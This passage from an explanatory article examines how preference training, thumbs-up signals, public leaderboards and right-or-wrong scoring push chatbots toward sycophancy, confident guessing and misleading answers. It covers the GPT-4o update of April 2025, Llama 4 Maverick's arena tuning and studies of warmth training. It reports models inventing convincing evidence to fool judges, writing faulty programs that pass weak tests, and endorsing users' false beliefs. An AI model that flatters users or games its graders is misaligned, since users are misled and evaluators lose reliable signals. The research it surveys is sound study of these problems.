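| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
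| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges tried at least as hard as before, using all their time on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. But flaws in the models' work had become harder to find. Before training, the story model sometimes started by defending answer A and finished by defending B. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence, which included statistics attributed to real-sounding research, was more convincing.

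These widely cited numbers need a large correction. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later review of the code, reports that the reward models for the story task never saw the stories, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. The software also cut the chatbot's copy of the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer. The chatbot could do little but guess, and the reward models could reward only arguments that sounded good.

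The reviewers fixed one of the three setups. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas before it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, it learned to do little better than guess. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they do not dispute that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The lead researcher of the original experiment told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but the reviewers reply that those judges had other aids.

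The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence of what happens when the grader cannot check the answer. A user who clicks thumbs-up on an explanation of her lease often cannot check it, whereas a rater with a search engine and an hour to spare can.

### How strong is the pull?

Two papers from 2026 give a more exact picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. They graded how far responses in three datasets of human preferences endorsed what the user had said. The first was the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots. The third, Community Alignment, came from a project about differences in values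 in which annotators in five countries compared responses.

| Data | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it appeared where the user had made a valid factual claim. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's visitors still chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable response was chosen slightly more often.

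Raters as a group do not simply want flattery, so whether a chatbot learns to correct people or go along with them may depend on which collection of preferences its developer trains it on.

Shapira and colleagues found similar variation in finished reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. When the researchers used such a model to pick the best of several drafts, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

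The average score can mislead when training is strong. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer half the time and otherwise chooses among ten flattering falsehoods. Nine of these are subtle, and each wins 55% of its comparisons with the correct answer. The tenth is absurd and wins 2%. The absurd one scores so low that the falsehoods on average score below the correct answer, and very gentle training makes falsehoods slightly less common. At a strength of 3, the absurd answer almost disappears, so a developer who checked only for absurd answers would see an improvement. But the subtle falsehoods become more common, and the chatbot now gives a falsehood 62% of the time.

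### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The main source is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

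OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update also added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are an example of *user signals*, data from ordinary use that a company uses to train or select models. OpenAI noted that the clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

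OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up calculation shows how changing only the weights of the signals can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.85 higher. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer scores about 0.16 higher overall. If it has half, the flattering answer scores about 0.18 higher.

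In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on post-training, thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate reward model to predict the clicks. That model would have learned from single responses rather than pairs, and Lambert suspects its score was too easy to raise. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the chatbot improves on whichever is easiest to raise.

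Clicks may also encourage sycophancy. Lambert cites a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. A user who believes something false will tend to reward a reply that agrees, while an independent rater may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues propose the same idea as a conjecture. The Chatbot Arena results fit this idea, because visitors judge answers to their own prompts, but the site differs from the other collections in many other ways.

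Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good. So did the *A/B test*, in which some users get a new version, others get the old one, and the company compares their behavior. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related issues, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

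The company therefore chose favorable numbers over a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The A/B test was poorly suited to show whether the unease was justified, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If users reward flattery with a click, a model trained on clicks will do well in a test that counts them.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

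In its account, OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations, which it had not done in April.

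OpenAI's account is frank and unusually detailed for a technology company, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI wrote that each change may have contributed, and that in some cases a chatbot's memory of the user makes sycophancy worse. Lambert also rejects the suspicion that OpenAI flattered users on purpose to keep them. People who train chatbots' behavior at several companies had told him they were not thinking about retention at all. That may well be true of the trainers, but other people at a company choose which results to celebrate.

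### The "code red" memo

In the memo declaring the "code red," Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. He also called for more speed, reliability and personalization, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. OpenAI was to pause side projects, such as its video generator Sora, for eight weeks.

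The approach dates back to the original GPT-4o of May 2024, according to the Journal article reproduced at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of these choices. People at the company called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization."

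People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), it did far better than expected. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, and one of the Journal's sources called the increase a "wow" bump. The company tracked the model's effect on daily users on internal dashboards and presented the results to employees at town-hall meetings. Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

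This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can become much more popular without becoming much better at hard problems. But the sources are anonymous, and the article neither gives a figure for the increase nor reports a fall in accuracy. Most people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as drafting an email, and a model can get better at those without improving on a science test. Some of the extra use surely came from people who found the answers more helpful, but the dashboards could not separate them from people who just enjoyed the answers more.

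OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. Altman's memo suggests he considered the earlier problem mostly solved and wanted to benefit more from user feedback. He wrote that better use of user signals should, for example, put OpenAI at the top of LM Arena.

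### Training and personalization in 2026

Such rewards no longer have to come from human choices. A developer can give a language model a list of criteria and have it judge the responses, as Anthropic did for part of Claude 2's training. This avoids the impatience of human raters, but somebody still has to choose the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. They then trained a small model with criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Emphasizing randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so automated judging does not inherently favor sycophancy.

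Personalization had a larger effect and needed no further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations that revealed a person's character also raised it, even when they were from someone other than the user, while long analytical text on other subjects slightly lowered it. The memo's requests for user signals and for personalization may therefore both increase inappropriate agreement, though in different ways.

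The competition has also changed. *OpenAI's Reset* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was winding down side projects, including Sora, after Anthropic had pulled ahead with its coding tool. Altman conceded that the company had made missteps in product direction and research. Developers can train a model to write better code without asking people which response they like.

### Rewards for being right

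For some tasks, software can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Developers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. If the Canberra question earns 1 point for the right year and nothing for the wrong one, tone does not affect the score. Training at a strength of 3 then cuts the rate of wrong answers from 50% to about 5%, whereas training on the raters' preferences raised it to 93%.

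Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of simulated approval. These models got more answers right, and when they were wrong, they misled the judges far less often. Sharma and colleagues replaced Claude 2's reward model with an ideal one that always scored truthful answers higher, and used it to pick from 4,096 deliberately sycophantic drafts. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about three-quarters of the time with Claude 2's actual reward model and about a quarter of the time with the ideal one, because some sets of drafts contained no honest answer.

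An automatic check can be too narrow, though. To earn the reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program had to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, a rule meant to imitate what human judges usually try. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed every test the judges wrote. It also wrote more tangled code, but the review of the experiment suggests that a tight length limit may have encouraged this. Shapira and colleagues classify such failures as mistakes in specifying the reward, which a developer can correct by adding tests. A preference for agreeable answers is harder to remove because the reward model has learned it accurately from the raters.

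They propose a correction for that case too. The developer subtracts a penalty from the preference score whenever the chatbot endorses a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. If endorsements always score 0.85 too high, the penalty is 0.85. This keeps sycophancy at its level before training and changes the rest of the chatbot's behavior as little as possible. The researchers have derived the correction mathematically but have not tried it in training. It also requires the developer to know which users are wrong, which is hard when the subject is a quarrel between sisters rather than a trivia question.

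Companies use both kinds of reward on the same chatbot. Lambert expects that the gains from verifiable rewards will level off eventually but that preference training will never be finished, because no test can establish the right tone for a condolence letter. He adds that a better personality makes a model more useful for coding and research, but that trainers find it extremely hard to separate this benefit from habits that merely keep people engaged.

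## What do public rankings and tests of chatbots reward?

In his memo, Altman named reaching the top of LM Arena as a goal. Such rankings can influence sales because buyers may rely on them instead of checking the chatbots' answers themselves. Some rankings count people's votes, so they reward whatever voters like. Others compare answers with an answer key, and many of these reward guessing.

### How votes become a rating

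Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. She picks the better one, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. Because visitors write their own prompts, developers cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of questions.

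Like most reward models, the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it converts the scores to the scale used for chess ratings. If model A leads model B by d points, then

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so d = 400 · log₁₀(P/(1 − P))

A model that wins 60% of its contests with another leads it by about 70 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%. Two models can therefore be several places apart on the list even when voters barely distinguish between them.

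In their 2024 slides, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric." The Chatbot Arena site had by then collected 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. Satisfaction is a reasonable standard for judging a condolence letter but a worse one for judging the answer to a history question. Still, the site's operators found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so the votes are far from arbitrary.

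Raters may still penalize factual errors too lightly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then tried rating each quality separately, including accuracy, which helped GPT-4 judge facts but did not significantly help the crowdworkers.

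### Taking style out of the votes

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on the site, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. The operators, then known as LMSYS, suspected that voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted answers. Their *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control.

The ordinary calculation explains each vote only by which two models took part. Style control adds four differences between the answers: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. In symbols,

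log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength after the correction, each z is a difference in style, and each γ shows how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The software estimates all the β and γ values together from the votes. It measures each difference as a proportion of the total, (A − B)/(A + B), so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. The difference is 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The software then rescales the differences so that the four γ values are comparable.

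Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. That equals about 43 rating points, compared with about 5 for an answer with one standard deviation more lists.

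The correction moved some models a long way. The site also ranked models on a subset of hard prompts, and models with statistically indistinguishable ratings could share a rank:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
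| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

ChatGPT stayed in first place, so its lead did not depend on length or formatting. The two small models fell furthest.

LMSYS warned that adjusting for answer length can overcorrect. A model that writes out its reasoning on a math problem gives a longer answer and is also more likely to be right, so the adjustment may take away credit the model deserves. Only an experiment that varied length at random could separate the effect of length from that of correctness, and LMSYS said it hoped to run one.

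Style control can also correct too little, because it covers only the features that someone has thought to count. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to those features after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Arena, as the site is now called, cautions that a positive tone may go along with better answers. None of these corrections checks facts, so style control makes the same adjustment for the two replies about Canberra that differ only in the year.

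### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version," which was different from the downloadable one. A note described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality."

The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the released version a few days later, it ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was customized to appeal to human voters, and changed its rules for submissions.

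The 30-place gap suggests that tuning for conversation can greatly improve a ranking, but it exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that many models' ratings were nearly equal, and that widely used versions of Claude ranked below older systems. The released Maverick was also more capable than 32nd place implies, at least by one measure. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many tests, though the two lists cover different models.

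Style control explains surprisingly little of the gap, moving the experimental version down only three places. Perhaps Meta's tuning had also made the answers more useful, or perhaps voters liked something about their manner that counting words and headers did not capture. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents software for measuring the personality traits that votes encourage, cites concerns about Maverick's verbose, emoji-heavy manner as a reason for building such tools.

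Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version to rank near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that many such benchmarks were easy to game, and that Meta preferred to rely on what its own users reported and the preferences their behavior revealed. Those measures also record what people like, but they come from people using the product for their own purposes.

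### The Leaderboard Illusion

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favored large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tested this way could publish only its best result. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

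Both advantages can raise a rating, but in different ways. Testing many variants helps partly through luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and chance in the votes gives each rating a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated copy will score about 20 points above its true strength, enough to turn an even contest into a 53% win rate. Luck of this size is plausible, because when Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, their ratings differed by 17 points.

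Data from the site helps a developer learn what visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another language model judging the answers. When they raised the share of the site's data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that those who got more tests had submitted more models. They said the public ranking shows a score only for the model a company releases, based on fresh votes. They also disputed the estimate of the open models' share, and pointed out that the result on ArenaHard involved no human votes. They were willing to change how the site chooses which models to show.

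The operators make a good point about fresh votes, because luck in the first round does not carry over to the second. But a company that tests 27 genuinely different variants can also choose the one whose manner voters like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage. Whether this is unfair depends on what the ranking is for, since choosing by votes is a legitimate way to find the model that visitors prefer but a poor way to find the most accurate one. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the site, so both sides had a stake in the argument.

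### What the ranking company sells

Chatbot Arena began as a university project. Its founders turned it into a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in early 2026. Anyone can still vote and see the rankings for free. The company earns money from evaluations, which it began selling in September 2025 to AI developers and other businesses that want to know how their models perform with Arena's users. In January 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported annualized sales of about $30 million.

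Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers pay for their ratings. Arena's public reprimand of Meta counts in its favor, although it came before the service began. Arena also has a reason to stay honest, since its ranking would lose its value to customers if people believed it was for sale. But even if Arena is honest, it sells information about which answers people prefer, and developers can use that information to improve the substance of their answers or to make them more charming.

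### Measuring style on its own

An average rating also hides differences in taste. Researchers computed separate rankings for individual Arena users, and most of these rankings had little or no correlation with the public one. Some of the mismatch is noise, since each person casts few votes, but people also ask about different subjects and prefer different conversational styles. A buyer might therefore want separate information about how a model communicates and how well it performs.

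In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-PersonalityBench, which measures communication style as a separate quality. Style control, by contrast, measures style to remove its effect from a general rating.

Leading models may differ less in manner than their marketing suggests. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) used chess-style ratings to compare frontier models on 144 personality traits. All the models tended to be systematic, methodical and analytical, and all suppressed traits such as remorse and sycophancy. A model rated low for a sycophantic manner can still go along with a user's mistake, because a methodical explanation can also support a false belief.

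Chatbots with similar manners can differ widely in ability. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. These scores came seven months after the personality ratings, so they cannot show whether the most capable models also have the most appealing style.

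AA-PersonalityBench is not one of the nine tests in the index, which divides its weight equally among office work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, most of these tests have strict criteria. In one coding test, a program that fails any essential check gets no credit. Style still has some influence through AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that makes up 15% of the index. Its score combines task success with the quality of the analysis and presentation. Counting presentation seems fair, because it is part of the quality of a report that a manager has to read.

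### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Tests with an answer key avoid the problem of voters who can't tell whether an answer is true. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero. A model therefore raises its expected score even by guessing a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right.

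Students fill in every blank when an exam gives no credit for leaving one empty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose ones that guess confidently, even if they also run a separate test for hallucination. The researchers therefore recommend changing the main tests.

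Its solution is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the deduction. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points and "I don't know" earn 0. The average score for answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · k

Answering pays when this is above zero, which happens when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, the test sets

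k = t/(1 − t)

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Raising t to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and the model should then decline even at 80% confidence.

Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA results, penalties reverse the order of the two models:

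| Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini, per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

Even a penalty of 0.05 points would put the newer model first. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, since neither was told of a penalty and they might have declined more questions if they had been.

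### Objections to penalties

One weakness of this scoring method is that a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models at either penalty, although it would be useless. That ranking may fairly reflect the quality of the models' answers on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen because models found them difficult. But a buyer would need to see how many questions a model answers correctly as well as its penalized score.

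No single value of t suits everyone, either. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while someone asking about a drug dose may want no answer below 99%, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore state t in the instructions, so that a test can use several values and check whether the model adjusts. To adjust correctly, the model must be able to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. If it is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% confident, it will keep answering those questions at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. The penalty exposes the miscalibration, but the model still needs training to correct it.

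With a threshold of t = 0.75, a model also gives the same answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, though a user would like to know the difference. Tests that score a model's stated probability can capture this, but they are harder to apply to ordinary answers, which may contain a dozen claims, each with a different level of confidence.

Exams for people have raised some of the same difficulties. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college entrance test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices. This penalty corresponds to t = 0.2, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. Critics complained that such scoring partly measured students' willingness to take risks. That matters less for a chatbot, because a developer can train it to follow the stated rule, and users need it to know when to take a risk anyway.

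A larger uncertainty is how much test scores cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically how a model should answer to get the highest score, but they did not train models under both scoring rules and compare them. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess, since OpenAI made gpt-5-thinking-mini much more willing to decline while most tests still gave no credit for declining. Votes create a similar incentive to answer, given how heavily the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked down refusals. A chatbot that often declined could score higher on a test that penalizes wrong answers but rank lower on Arena.

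### Tests that have changed

Some tests now give credit for declining to answer. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. This is Kalai and colleagues' formula with t = 0.5. The company's Decision Index, for models that classify documents and make similar choices, also includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

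The Intelligence Index uses AA-Omniscience less directly, giving 10% of its weight to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

These weights also imply a confidence threshold for guessing. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines the other 25. Its accuracy is 50%, and its hallucination rate is also 50%, because it answered 25 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it instead guesses on one of the declined questions, it gains about 0.05 points on the index if it is right and loses 0.1 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only when it is more than about 67% sure. The threshold would differ for a model with a different record.

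The rest of the index mostly still uses the older kind of scoring. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions that makes up 10% of the index, gives credit only for correct answers. A model with 5% confidence in an answer should therefore guess on HLE-Diamond, though it should decline to answer on AA-Omniscience.

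## Does making a chatbot warmer make it less accurate?

Artificial Analysis scores a model's personality and its knowledge on separate tests, but a developer may not be able to change one without changing the other. Warmth can make people less accurate, as when friends soften bad news or tell white lies to avoid a quarrel, and language models learned to write from text by people who do this.

### Five models retrained to be warm

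Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) by retraining GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b). For training material, they took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They call for empathy, reassurance, an informal style and "validating" the user's feelings, but no emojis.

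The researchers then adjusted each model to make the warm replies more likely. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses only examples, without a rater or reward model. They trained the models for ten passes through the examples but tested the versions saved after two, because their warmth leveled off after that. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

Each model answered 500 questions from each of three tests, plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. For the medical test, the researchers reworded exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a brother or a wife. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four:

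| Test | Average rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, includes the example of whether coughing stops a heart attack. Most models answer that it does not, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

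Next, the researchers added a sentence or two to the same questions. In some versions, the user mentioned an emotion, flattered the model or stated a wrong answer as her own belief. The warm models made more errors than the originals in every case, but the size of the gap varied:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
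| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap in error rates when users state false beliefs. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when users expressed no belief, so roughly 4 points come from a greater tendency to agree with users.

### Percentage points or percent?

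According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate," which is a different quantity. A model that gets 80% of its answers right would fall to 50% if it lost 30 percentage points, but to 56% if it lost 30% of its accuracy.

The range in the published paper is in percentage points. It does not describe a typical result, because none of the four tests shows an average rise in errors as large as 10 points. It can only describe particular models on particular tests or with particular additions to the question. The best single figure for a plain question is a rise of 7.4 points. That is still a large change for models that were usually right to begin with. Relative to where they started, error rates rose by an average of 60%.

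### What the controls ruled out

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

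The most important control was training models to be colder. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style and retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If retraining on these conversations in itself reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

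This control has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because the cold model's training was unstable, so the comparison between those two models is not quite fair. Second, a cold style may itself affect accuracy. Suppose that retraining lowers a model's accuracy by 6 points, whatever the tone, and that a direct style raises it by 6. The cold model would show no loss, and readers would wrongly blame warmth for the loss that retraining caused in the warm model.

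### A neutral comparison

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They rebuilt the training material from the same source, on a larger scale of 15,870 conversations. One version had warm replies, and another kept ChatGPT's original replies. They used both to retrain three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows:

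| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

On average, training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the single questions used in the tests. On TriviaQA, however, warm replies reduced accuracy more than the originals did for two of the models and much less for the third.

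They then retrained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. When the replies in these examples were warm, average accuracy on the same three tests fell by no more than a point. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model warmer without making it forget facts, although training on similar questions may have hidden some loss of knowledge.

Warm training still reduced honesty on another test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states. Scores fell for all three models, by 15 points on average. A second version of the training examples used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for users' mistaken opinions, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Training on that version raised honesty by 20 points in one model and lowered it by 6 and 8 in the others. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual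 scores are noisy, but a mismatch with the test doesn't easily explain the drop after uniformly warm training.

The two groups may both be right, because they studied models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues retrained only models with about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and the smallest model in their study was the only one whose general knowledge declined. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any careless retraining, while tone may matter more in large ones. Neither group ran a neutral control on a large model, which would test this.

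### Why would warmth cost accuracy?

One explanation is that training a model on style weakens abilities that the training doesn't exercise. The results for small models support this explanation, but it is incomplete. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm, without further training, could also increase errors, although the effect was smaller and less consistent. When the questions included false beliefs, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points.

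Shi and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, whose score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model had not forgotten the answers. With the same instruction, Llama-8b's score rose from 39% to 65% in mathematics but fell from 43% to 22% in medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed instruction happened to encourage the model to reason in steps.

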